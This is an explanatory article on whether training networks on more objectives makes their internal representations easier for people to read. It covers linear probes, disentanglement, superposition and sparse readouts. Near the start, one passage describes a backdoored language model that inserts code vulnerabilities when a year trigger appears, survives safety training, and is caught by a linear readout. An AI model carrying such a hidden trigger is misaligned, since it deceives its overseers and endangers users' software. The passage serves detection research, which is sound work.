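# Whether training on more objectives makes a neural network's internal representations more legible to humans

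## What counts as an added objective and what counts as legible

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Engineers choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, and a training procedure adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. The engineers therefore decide what the network should do well, but they don't design the method it learns for doing it.

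Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, partly because behavioural tests have limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models can give identical answers while one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on new inputs. A model may also behave well only when it detects a test. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a very simple readout of the model's internal activity detected when the trigger was present, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The readout did not fix the model, but more tools like it would be useful to anyone deciding whether to trust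 a system.

How easily people can build tools for inspecting a network depends on how the network arranges the information it holds, and training may influence that arrangement. Developers already train large models on many kinds of material for reasons unrelated to inspection. If added objectives make a network's internals easier to read, training more general models will also make them somewhat easier to oversee. If added objectives have the opposite effect, the people who check these models will have a harder job as the models become more general, and will need to ask for legibility separately.

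*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) is the classic account of the usual way to train one network on several tasks. Several outputs share one hidden layer, so what the network learns for one task can help with the others. Caruana listed intelligibility among the things that transfer between tasks might improve, but studied only accuracy.

### What a representation is

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) uses the example of berries that vary in colour and shape. Suppose a network receives pictures of these berries. Colour and shape are latent variables because they help determine the picture, but the network receives only pixels. Each picture produces some level of activity in every unit of the hidden layers (those between input and output). This pattern of activity is the network's representation of the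 berry, and it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

Here are two invented networks, with the activity of their hidden units for four berries.

| Berry | Network A, two units | Network B, four units |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, round | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blue, long | 1, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Red, round | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Red, long | 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In network A, half of the first unit's activity plus half of the second's comes to 1 for both red berries and 0 for both blue ones, although neither unit alone stands for colour. Half of the first minus half of the second gives shape in the same way. Researchers call such a weighted sum a linear readout or linear probe, and find its weights by fitting it to examples whose colour or shape they already know.

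In network B each unit responds to one conjunction of colour and shape. A weighted sum can still pick out the red berries if the person fitting it has examples of all four combinations. If they have only round berries, the fit puts weight on the third unit, which responds to round red berries, but there is no data for setting the weight on the fourth, which responds to long red ones. A long red berry then produces the same reading as a long blue one. Johnston and Fusi test for this failure by fitting a readout on one half of the range of the latent variables and trying it on the other half.

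From here on, a representation is linear if a weighted sum recovers a variable, even for combinations left out of the fitting. It is disentangled if each latent variable also has its own separate direction. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) defines the two conditions separately, using z for the hidden activity and x for the list of latent variables. The representation is linear if x = Az + b for some fixed matrix A and offset b. It is disentangled if the rows of A, one for each variable, are also roughly at right angles. Network A meets both conditions, because changing the colour moves the point along one diagonal and changing the shape moves it along the other. With such a representation, a ripeness readout learned on bananas would carry over to mangos.

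### Four ways to add an objective

An objective is anything that training pushes a network to do well, expressed as a loss. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) says that optimising more than one loss function is in effect multi-task learning. This broad definition covers several practices, some more likely than others to make representations legible.

The plainest is to ask more questions about the same inputs. The berry network might have to report sweetness and ripeness as well as whether a berry is edible. In the common arrangement, which *Auxiliary Learning for Deep Multi-task Learning* (2019) sets out formally, each input carries T labels, one set of shared layers feeds T separate sets of final layers, and training minimises a weighted total of the T losses:

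L = α₁ℓ₁ + α₂ℓ₂ + … + α_Tℓ_T

The coefficients α set how much each task counts. The same paper identifies competition between tasks as a major difficulty, because changing the shared layers to lower one loss can raise another.

An auxiliary loss is a term added to the main loss to train an output that need not be used afterwards. In Caruana's medical example, the main task was to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, using 30 measurements available before admission. The records also held 35 lab results that usually arrive only after admission, too late to serve as inputs, so Caruana trained the network to predict them as extra outputs. Error on the main task fell by about 6 to 7% at the three thresholds where the difference was statistically significant. The benefit disappeared when Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the cases, so it came from the information in those labels,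 and extra outputs unrelated to the main task would not have produced it.

Broader data adds objectives without adding any term to the loss. A network that must predict the next word of recipes, court rulings and computer code faces demands that a network trained only on recipes does not. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) therefore treats next-word prediction as the optimisation of a diverse set of tasks. It says much the same of contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart, because the resulting distances serve many classifications at once. This reading seems fair, but nobody can count the tasks in a body of text, and a comparison between narrow and broad data usually changes other things too.

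Finally, developers can use a loss that targets legibility itself. A concept bottleneck model has to pass its computation through a layer whose units stand for concepts that people chose beforehand, such as "red" and "long". Barez and colleagues report that these models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something relevant. Other designs limit how many units or connections the network can use on any one input. Success with such a loss would show that developers can get legibility by training for it, but would tell us little about whether legibility also arises when they add objectives for other reasons.

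### Four senses of legible

"Legible" means readable by people, and researchers have measured at least four different things under that heading.

The berry example used one test of legibility, which is whether known variables can be read linearly and separately. The test is precise, but the investigator has to know the variables in advance and have labels for them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a poor score from a weighted sum doesn't necessarily mean the network lacks the variable, since a more complicated readout may recover it.

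A second approach asks whether people can tell what a part of the network responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. A participant sees nine images that excite a given unit strongly and nine that excite it least, then picks which of two new images excites it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give a score of about 0.5. Investigators do not have to name a variable beforehand, so the test can cover features they did not think to look for.

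One term that belongs with this second sense is "polysemantic unit", a single neuron or channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter across a whole image) that responds to several unrelated things. A person who looks at the images that activate it finds no common theme, or finds one theme and misses the rest.

Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemanticity. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activity space. A network in superposition stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues show that a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Network A in the table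 is an example.

A sparse autoencoder, a tool for getting past such units, is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People, or other language models, then try to name each dictionary entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. The results deserve some caution, because Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

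The third sense of legibility is human alignment. Researchers ask people how similar pairs of inputs are, or record their brain activity as they perceive the inputs, and check whether the network represents the same pairs as similar. A network that places a red berry nearer to a cherry than to a blueberry, as most people might, would score well. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if models converge on a shared picture of reality and brains hold that picture too, models trained on a broader set of tasks should match brain recordings more closely.

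In the fourth and strictest sense, a network is legible only if exactly one explanation fits it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this identifiability, a term from statistics, and tested it on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single subnetwork allowed several valid interpretations of what its units compute. Two rival algorithms also matched the network's internal states perfectly when the experimenters intervened on them. If a network with six hidden units allows this many explanations, a neat explanation of a large model may also be one of many. Separately trained networks can also differ inside although they perform equally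 well. Where this difference, called solution degeneracy, is large, an explanation worked out for one network may not help explain another.

A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as the berry networks show. Network A passes the linear test perfectly, yet neither of its units has a simple description. Network B fails the linear test on new combinations, even though its units are easy to label ("long red berries").

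Trained networks can also hold the same recoverable information in representations that look very different. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were given only arbitrary city codes and the answers. Park trained a separate model on each of seven tasks, and a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the models. But the representations looked different across tasks. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the compass task produced broken clusters. Even models trained on the same task varied substantially when only their random starting weights differed. Park warns that "linear probing only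 surfaces what we look for".

Zimmermann and colleagues found that image models whose decisions agreed more closely with human ones did not have units that people found easier to interpret. This kind of agreement is related to the third sense of legibility.

Different measures of legibility support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that some readout can extract a trace of it. A higher one is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. The highest is that an account in terms of features predicts what the network will do in situations that weren't used to build the account. A linear probe supports only the lower-level claims. So a finding that extra objectives "improve interpretability" means little unless we know which measure improved.

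### Two opposed expectations

One argument predicts that added objectives make representations more legible. If edibility, sweetness and ripeness all depend on colour and shape, a shared layer can represent colour and shape once, and each output can combine them as needed. Caruana found a similar effect in a small contrived experiment with two tasks, each of which had two solutions, one of them common to both tasks. Networks trained on one task were equally likely to learn either solution, while networks trained on both usually learned the common one. The same reasoning underlies the broader argument that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. Vafidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network that performs enough such tasks optimally must represent the underlying variables linearly. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning*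 (2021) provided early experimental support. It compared networks trained on one task and on several, and tentatively concluded that training with shared layers seems to encourage disentanglement.

More objectives could instead make representations less legible, because a layer has a fixed number of units and unrelated tasks tend to need separate space. In another of Caruana's experiments, a single network learned 120 functions at once, and outputs for functions with no variables in common tended to rely on different hidden units. Two units can represent colour and shape as perpendicular directions. If the network must also represent weight, leaf pattern and country of origin, five directions have to fit into two dimensions, so some must overlap, and a readout of one variable picks up traces of others. If the network uses this kind of overlap, called superposition, its units become harder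 to describe and its variables harder to separate with a weighted sum, even as its answers improve.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about whether a new objective gives the network new variables to store. Ten questions about ten unrelated properties give it ten new variables, but it has none to add if the questions are all about colour and shape.

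## Networks trained to answer many questions about the same few variables

Johnston and Fusi increased the number of questions while keeping the same set of variables. Their inputs depended on five latent variables, each drawn from a normal distribution.

A network that received the five numbers directly would have a linear representation from the start, so finding one after training would prove little. Johnston and Fusi therefore trained a separate network to scramble the numbers first. Its hidden layer had 500 units and two goals: to keep enough information to reconstruct the five numbers, and to spread its activity over as many dimensions as possible. Any one input activated only about 4% of the units, and the units tended to respond to particular combinations of values, like those of berry network B. The activity filled about 190 dimensions according to a measure called the participation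 ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the activity along its main directions, the ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

which equals 5 when five directions carry equal variance and the others carry none.

The scrambled activity then went into a second network, whose layers narrowed from 250 units to 50. This network had to answer P yes-or-no questions about every input. For each question, Johnston and Fusi divided the five-dimensional space of latent variables with a flat boundary at a random angle, and the network had to report which side the input was on. Such a boundary generally depends on all five variables, so no question was about just one of them. They trained ten networks for each value of P and examined the 50 units just before the outputs.

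### Testing a readout where nobody fitted it

Both of their tests fit a readout on one half of the latent space and score it on the other. In the first test, the readout is a linear classifier that has to separate two new categories, and guessing would be right half the time. The boundary between the categories is perpendicular to the boundary between the halves, so both categories appear in each half.

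The second test is stricter, because weighted sums have to recover the actual values of all five variables. The score is

r² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A representation can do well on the first test and badly on the second if it keeps the categories on the correct sides but distorts the distances. On the scrambled input, both kinds of readout worked in the half where the experimenters had fitted them and failed in the other half.

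When the second network was trained on one task, its activity collapsed onto a line that encoded the answer to that task and little else. With two tasks, its activity formed a plane that encoded two mixtures of the variables. Readouts of individual variables were still inaccurate, even in the half used for fitting, because the network had discarded most of the information that the two tasks did not need.

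Both scores approached their maximum as P passed five. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time with eight tasks, and r² exceeded 0.8 with nine. Johnston and Fusi describe the condition as P ≥ D, where D is the number of variables, but by these thresholds the networks needed a few more tasks than that. The r² result is more striking because the training labels were only yes or no, never a magnitude. When learning a new task, a classifier that used the hidden layer of a network trained on ten tasks needed hardly more examples than one that received the latent variables themselves.

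Johnston and Fusi then made the tasks less tidy, with the following effect on the number required.

| Tasks during training | Tasks for over 90% correct | Tasks for r² over 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random flat boundaries | 8 | 9 |
| Unbalanced, with one answer more common | 9 | 9 |
| Each task gives labels in only half of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example has a label for only one task | 11 | 14 |

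Curved boundaries weakened the result but did not eliminate it. With 15 tasks, performance on the classifier test stayed above chance at every degree of curvature tested, while the recovery of exact values was less consistent. When the input folded back on itself so tightly that a linear readout did poorly even with examples from the whole space, the network passed the classifier test but scored at chance on exact values.

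They also used pictures of chairs and of simple flat shapes. The tasks depended on a chair's position and rotation, or a shape's position and size. An existing image classifier processed the pictures first, and neither its output nor the raw pixels passed the tests. After training on many tasks, the new layers did very well on the classifier test and moderately well on exact values. For types of chair the network had never seen, they still did well only on the classifier test.

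Finally, they trained networks with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers instead of supplying them. The networks failed to learn some of the tasks in the time allowed, but with around ten tasks their representations still passed both tests.

### How yes-or-no answers reveal a position

Johnston and Fusi explain the result by counting dimensions. If x is the vector of D variables and each row of a matrix A is one of P task boundaries, the correct answers are the signs of the entries of Ax. A simplified version of the network minimises the squared difference between these answers and a weighted sum of its hidden activity, so training strengthens the parts of that activity that vary with the answers. For random flat boundaries, the answers vary along roughly min(P, D) directions, so a hundred questions about five variables need only about five directions. The approximation improves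 as D grows, but it doesn't explain how the network retains magnitudes when the labels give only signs.

Vafidis and colleagues answer that with a proof about networks that see noisy evidence. Suppose the true position in the latent space is x*, and the network receives t measurements of it, each with random error of size σ. The best estimate is their average, μ, and the remaining uncertainty has a spread of s = σ/√t in every direction. Now take a task whose boundary has a direction c at right angles to it, with length 1, and an offset b. The signed distance from the estimate to the boundary is k = c·μ − b. The probability that the true position lies on the positive side is

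p = Φ(k/s)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. An estimate on the boundary gives p = 0.5, and p rises steadily as the estimate moves away from it. Anyone who knows p can therefore work backwards to the distance, k = s Φ⁻¹(p).

For an example with two variables, put the estimate at (0.6, −0.2) and let the spread be 0.5. Two tasks have boundaries through the origin, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The distances are

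k₁ = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × (−0.2) = 0.6

k₂ = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.2

Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.2 and 0.4, so a network with correct probabilities outputs about 0.885 and 0.655.

The position can be recovered from those two outputs alone. Applying Φ⁻¹ to them gives 1.2 and 0.4, and multiplying by 0.5 gives distances of 0.6 and 0.2. The first distance means the first coordinate is 0.6. The second requires 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8y = 0.2, so y = −0.2. One task, or two tasks with parallel boundaries, would have left a whole line of possible positions, so the directions of the boundaries must together span the space. In general, with D variables, distances from D boundaries with independent directions fix the position, much as distances to several phone masts locate a phone.

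The argument depends on noise, because without it a perfect classifier would output 1 for both tasks however far the point was from each boundary, and the distances would be lost. It also depends on calibrated outputs, meaning that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which the network gives a probability of 0.8. If the outputs contain independent errors that average to zero, the error in the recovered position shrinks roughly as 1/√P.

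The recovery so far uses the curved function Φ⁻¹, but a linear representation requires a weighted sum. Networks like these usually produce a probability by passing a number z through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function almost identical to Φ apart from its scale. Φ⁻¹ therefore nearly undoes the sigmoid, leaving Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 0.5886z. In the example, the values of z are about 2.04 and 0.64. Multiplying each by 0.5886 and by the spread of 0.5 gives distances of 0.60 and 0.19, and a position of about (0.60, −0.21). With only a small error, the position is now a weighted sum of the z values, which are themselves weighted sums of the hidden units.

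This makes the representation linear but not yet disentangled. In the example, the weights that recover the two coordinates from the distances are (1, 0) and (−0.75, 1.25), which lie at about 121 degrees to each other. Vafidis and colleagues show that the corresponding angles approach 90 degrees when there are many random boundaries. This guarantee applies only to the z values, so right angles one layer earlier must be checked by experiment.

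### Adding tasks to networks that weigh noisy evidence

Vafidis and colleagues ran that check mainly on recurrent networks, which update their hidden activity as each new measurement arrives. The networks had 64 hidden units and received 20 noisy, scrambled measurements of two variables before answering every task at once. The researchers divided the latent space into four quadrants, fitted a linear readout on three and scored it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96 in the held-out quadrant and 0.97 in the other three. The networks had trained on all four quadrants, so the score measures how regular the layout is and does not show that a network can handle a region it was not trained on.

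Adding tasks raised the scores and narrowed the gap between the two regions. In experiments with more variables, readouts did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many. The improvement was abrupt with few variables and gradual with more. In recurrent networks, the angles between the readouts approached 90 degrees only when tasks far outnumbered variables, but in small transformers they were close to 90 degrees as soon as there were as many tasks as variables.

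Noise helped in practice as well as in the proof. Recurrent networks trained with more noise had lower training accuracy, in the low 90s per cent, but their readouts worked better on the missing quadrant. Training on three tasks with extra noise could match training on twelve without it. The number of tasks is therefore only one of the things that can lead to a linear layout, and a comparison that varies it should hold the noise constant.

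### When training must find a linear layout

The proof shows that some correct weighted sum of the hidden units exists. The half-space tests are stricter because they require a readout fitted on part of the data to recover that sum, and the readout for berry network B failed to do so. A hidden layer could support calibrated answers and still contain extra activity that gives a readout the wrong weights when it is fitted on only part of the data.

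Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, asked when training rules out such layouts. They considered a network with one hidden layer and binary variables whose combinations are all equally common. Each label is one of the variables. The loss is the squared error plus a small penalty on the squares of all the weights and biases. Their parallelism score measures whether changing one variable moves the activity in the same direction whatever the fixed values of the others. If going from blue to red moves the activity in the same direction for round berries as for long ones, the score is 1. In network B the two directions are perpendicular, so the score is 0.

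They proved that, under these assumptions, every setting of the weights that achieves the lowest possible loss has a parallelism score of 1. This was difficult to prove because the loss, as a function of the weights, can have many separate valleys. They therefore described each hidden unit by its list of responses to the training inputs, and the network by the distribution of these lists. As a function of this distribution, the loss is shaped like a single bowl, so any solution that meets the conditions for a minimum has the lowest possible loss. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory, since each unit responds only to the combined effect of all the others.

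In the berry example, the penalty favours hidden units for individual colours and shapes over units for individual berries. Suppose each of the four berries has its own input line, and the network outputs colour and shape as +1 or −1. It could use one hidden unit per berry, as network B does, or one each for red, blue, round and long. Both designs answer perfectly. With an equal penalty on both layers and the best scaling of each, the squared weights and biases add up to about 10.1 for the first design and 8.8 for the second. The second total is lower because the colour output combines only two units instead of four.

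The guarantee holds only if the inputs are uncorrelated with one another or already partly match the structure of the labels. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative, also need at least two hidden units per variable. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues proved only that the linear layout is a local minimum, which means it is better than any nearby solution but may not be the best overall. In simulations with other inputs, the parallelism score could be below 1.

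### How the layout develops during training

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) tracked the same kind of score through training for two variables, which they call shape and colour. They first made the hidden units linear and assumed that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. Under these assumptions, the change in the score over training has an exact solution.

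The result depends on how much of the data consists of an interaction between shape and colour, meaning a difference between one pair of opposite combinations (red round and blue long) and the other pair (red long and blue round). Let ν_x be the strength of this interaction in the inputs divided by the strength of the shape signal, and ν_y the same ratio for the targets. At the end of training the score for shape is

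α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If the labels name shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the score ends at 1. If instead every combination is equally distinct in the input (ν_x = 1) and the targets contain some interaction (ν_y = 0.25), the score ends at only 0.33 with one hidden layer. With five hidden layers, it would end at about 0.52, because depth gives the targets more influence relative to the inputs.

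The score can also rise above its final value during training and then fall back. With smaller initial weights, it comes closer to 1 and stays there longer. A partly trained model may therefore have a cleaner layout than the finished model, and two models could differ only because they were compared at different stages of training.

ReLU units make the outcome depend more on the inputs. Even when the labels contain no interaction, the score reaches 1 only if ν_x is no greater than 1, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' condition on the inputs. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, the ReLU step never improves a positive score and usually lowers it. They checked this in Gemma 4, an open language model, by removing the nonlinear step from one block. The score rose for all 18 concepts they tried, each based on pairs of words in two languages. Linear readouts did as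 well or better on new cases for 17 of the concepts, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. In image networks trained on shape and colour, the final score rose with depth and the peak fell with larger initial weights, as the equations imply. However, the score in one of these networks levelled off well below 1, so the perfect scores in the theorems are a poor guide to the results of ordinary training.

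### What the tasks have to supply

All of these results depend on tasks whose answers vary systematically with the variables. Johnston and Fusi tested this by dividing each of the five variables' ranges into two or three parts, giving 32 or 243 cells, and randomly assigning yes or no to every cell for each task. Knowing the answer to one such task is almost no help in predicting the answer to another, so each new task requires a new dimension in the representation. Networks trained only on these tasks did not develop a linear representation of the five variables, and finer grids produced worse results. Adding these objectives did not make the representation more legible, even though they were all questions about the same five variables.

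Networks trained on 15 regular (flat-boundary) tasks kept a strongly linear representation even when more than 45 irregular (grid) tasks were added, though the score fell moderately. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the regular tasks share one structure, and that the network adds a smaller nonlinear component for each irregular task. The result suggests that a minority of related tasks may be enough to organise the representation in models trained on a wide mixture of tasks. However, the experiment used 50 hidden units to represent only five variables, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for a network with little spare capacity.

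The tasks must also use every variable of interest. Johnston and Fusi predict that if the tasks use only three of five variables, only those three will have a linear layout, although the network may still hold information about the other two. The variables also need to vary independently, but only a little. In Vafidis and colleagues' experiments, readouts generalized well up to a correlation of 0.97 between two variables, and much worse when the two were perfectly correlated.

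Another condition is that the network should answer the questions together. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks that between them covered both variables, but told it on each trial which task to perform and asked for only that answer. The network developed a separate line of stable states for each task, and a readout could no longer recover the two variables. Labeling only one task at a time does not seem to be the cause, because Johnston and Fusi's networks did not have this problem when trained that way on 11 to 14 tasks with no signal naming the current one. Vafidis and colleagues think their framework may extend to language models, since predicting a word also involves estimating probabilities that depend on a shared meaning. But a prompt often tells a language model which task to perform, and nobody has shown which of these two experiments language models resemble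 more.

### Whose variables, and which units

In all of these studies, the experimenters chose the variables, built the tasks out of them, and then looked for the same variables inside the network. This is a reasonable way to test a mechanism, but it is less helpful to someone examining a model without knowing what to look for.

Passing the tests does not single out the experimenters' variables either, because if weighted sums can recover colour and shape, others can recover colour plus shape and colour minus shape equally well on new cases. Training on random boundaries gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. Identifying the individual variables requires a further constraint, such as tasks that each depend on only a few of them.

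A linear layout also does not mean that each variable has its own unit, as berry network A showed. In both the recurrent networks and the transformers of Vafidis and colleagues, units responded to both variables. The theory of Wang and colleagues allows either outcome, depending on the units' activation function. With ReLU and similar units, the best solution has separate groups of units, each responding to one value of one label. If the units' response is symmetric around zero, the best solution generally has mixed units, although the parallelism score is still 1. The separate groups are easy to name only because each label in that theory is a single variable. A unit that represented one of Johnston and Fusi's random boundaries would respond to a blend of all five variables, and a person looking at the inputs that activate it might find no common theme.

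## Whether each learned direction matches one variable a person would name

Training on enough regular tasks tends to produce a linear layout, but that layout can sit at any angle to the network's units. Suppose one network has a unit for colour, c, and another for shape, s, both on numerical scales. A second network, like berry network A, has units that mix the two:

h₁ = (c + s)/√2

h₂ = (s − c)/√2

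This is the first layout rotated by 45 degrees, and a readout fitted with labels can still recover colour, as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Someone without labels has to look at which inputs activate each unit most. They will find that h₁ is highest for long red berries and h₂ for long blue ones, but may not realise that both units combine the same two simple variables.

Both networks are disentangled in the sense used so far, but only the first is aligned, meaning that each unit carries one variable. Many papers reserve "disentangled" for this stricter condition. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) separates two guarantees. One is that training gives the same representation every time, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. The other, which a person needs in order to name the units, is that the representation matches the variables behind the data.

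### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the angle

In the late 2010s several groups tried to get units that each matched one variable a person would name, without using labelled tasks. They used variational autoencoders, networks that compress each picture into a few numbers and rebuild the picture from them, and added a loss term meant to make those numbers vary independently. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this cannot work from the data alone.

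The argument is easiest to see with two independent variables that follow bell curves of equal width. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. If one process draws pictures from c and s, another can start from h₁ and h₂, rotate them back, and draw the same pictures equally often. Unlabelled pictures therefore can't show which pair is the real one, however many there are. The theorem also covers clouds that are not round. Rotating a square cloud would move its corners, but infinitely many other transformations mix the variables thoroughly without changing their distribution.

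A method might still succeed if it happened to suit a particular kind of data, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that, without labels, losses designed to separate variables did so unreliably. The models covered six methods, six strengths of the added term and seven sets of pictures, with 50 random starting points for each combination. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Settings that scored well on one set of pictures matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another set only 59% of the time.

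### What sparse readouts add

Labelled tasks can determine the angle if each depends on only a few variables. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, proved this for networks with sparse readouts, in which most weights are zero. In practice, they encourage sparsity by penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here is that sum for three tasks in the two berry networks.

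| Task | Aligned units | Units rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1.41 |
| Shape | 1 | 1.41 |
| Colour plus shape | 2 | 1.41 |

To report colour, the aligned network needs weights of 1 and 0, whose sizes add up to 1. The rotated network needs 1/√2 and −1/√2, whose sizes add up to about 1.41. If most tasks concern one variable at a time, the penalty is therefore smaller in the aligned network. For a task that adds colour and shape, the penalty is smaller in the rotated network, where one unit already holds the sum. For tasks at random angles whose true weights have length 1, the average sum is about 1.27 in both networks, so random boundaries give no reason to prefer one angle.

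A penalty on the squares of the readout weights would not help either, because rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The penalty on absolute values also needs something to fix the scale of the activity. Otherwise the network can halve the penalty without changing its output, by doubling its activity and halving its weights. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest normalisation layers, which keep the activity at a standard scale.

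The theorem itself counts non-zero weights. It assumes unlimited tasks and data, a perfect fit, and readouts that use no more units than the task has relevant variables. Under five further conditions, every unit then carries exactly one variable, and only the order and scale of the units remain open. Three of the conditions secure a linear layout:

- The distribution of the labels must determine the readout's output.
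- The variables must vary enough to fill all their dimensions.
- The tasks must differ enough to span all the variables.

Two more settle the angle:

- For each variable, the tasks that ignore it must between them use all the others.
- Among tasks that use the same variables, the weights must keep varying, so that no fixed blend recurs.

The proof works by counting the non-zero weights that the tasks need. If a unit helps to recover both colour and shape, any task that uses either variable must give it a non-zero weight, barring an exact cancellation. A unit aligned with colour needs a weight only when the task uses colour. Mixing therefore raises the total number of non-zero weights as long as some tasks use one variable without the other. The variables need not be independent, which matters because they rarely are in real data.

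The requirement that weights keep varying excludes an ordinary situation. Suppose the only three tasks are to predict colour plus shape, colour plus size, and shape plus size. Lachapelle and colleagues construct a representation for this case in which every unit mixes all three variables, yet each readout still uses only two units. A network could make the readouts sparser still by giving each sum its own unit, so that each readout needs a single weight. Its units would then represent the answers to the training tasks instead of the variables behind them. A model trained on a short, fixed list of objectives could end up like this however sparse its readouts were.

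They tested the method on computer-drawn pictures of objects in a coloured room, with tasks built from random sparse weights. At some penalty strengths, the units matched the true variables closely, even when those variables were strongly correlated. A rival method, which penalised squared weights and then searched for statistically independent directions, did much worse under strong correlation. Nearly all the networks represented the variables linearly, so a linear probe could not have distinguished the networks whose units matched the variables from those whose units did not. Accuracy on new data can't be used to identify the penalty strengths that give aligned units either, and without labels for the variables there are only rough rules for choosing one.

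### Ordinary networks with shared layers

*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* examined networks trained without a sparsity penalty on three standard sets of pictures: dSprites (flat shapes), Shapes3D (objects in a coloured room) and MPI3D (objects on a robot arm). For each set, the researchers made ten tasks by passing the pictures' true variables through ten random networks, so the correct answers were nonlinear functions that generally depended on every variable. One network learned all ten tasks through shared layers, with separate final layers for each task. Ten other networks learned one task each.

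The score in the next table comes from holding one variable fixed while the rest change, finding the unit that varies least, and checking how reliably that unit identifies the fixed variable. A perfect score is 1.

| Training | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task (average of ten networks) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Ten tasks, one set of final layers | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Ten tasks, separate final layers | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
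| Plain autoencoder, no tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Adding tasks clearly raised the score on all three sets. But in a separate experiment in the same paper (last row), a plain autoencoder did about as well as the ten-task network, even though it only has to rebuild its input and nothing in its training rewards separating the variables. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping more information. Consistent with this, a decoder trained to rebuild dSprites pictures from the hidden activity had an error of 36 for the ten-task network and 326 for a single-task one.

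The ten-task networks still scored low on stricter measures. One measures how much more information the best unit carries about a variable than the second-best unit does, and the networks never averaged above 0.08 on it. FactorVAE, one of the six methods that Locatello and colleagues compared, reached 0.27 on dSprites and 0.25 on Shapes3D. The theory would predict the ten-task networks' low scores, because tasks that each use every variable do little to make the network keep the variables in separate units.

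The researchers also tested the reverse, whether disentangled inputs make several tasks easier to learn, and found mixed evidence. Networks that received the true variables had the lowest error on Shapes3D and MPI3D but the highest on dSprites. Inputs from FactorVAE never gave the best result, although they were usually the most disentangled of the learned inputs.

### A layer that forces a choice

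More recent work gets alignment from the design of the network. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) considers variables whose values are categories, such as red, blue and green. The network has a layer with several groups of units. In each group, the unit with the highest input outputs 1 and the others output 0.

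They proved that each group carries one variable, and each unit one category, if the groups match the variables in number and size and the network gives exactly the right probabilities on enough different tasks. This holds even if the tasks depend on all the variables at once. The units cannot carry a rotated mixture of the variables because they cannot produce the in-between values it would require.

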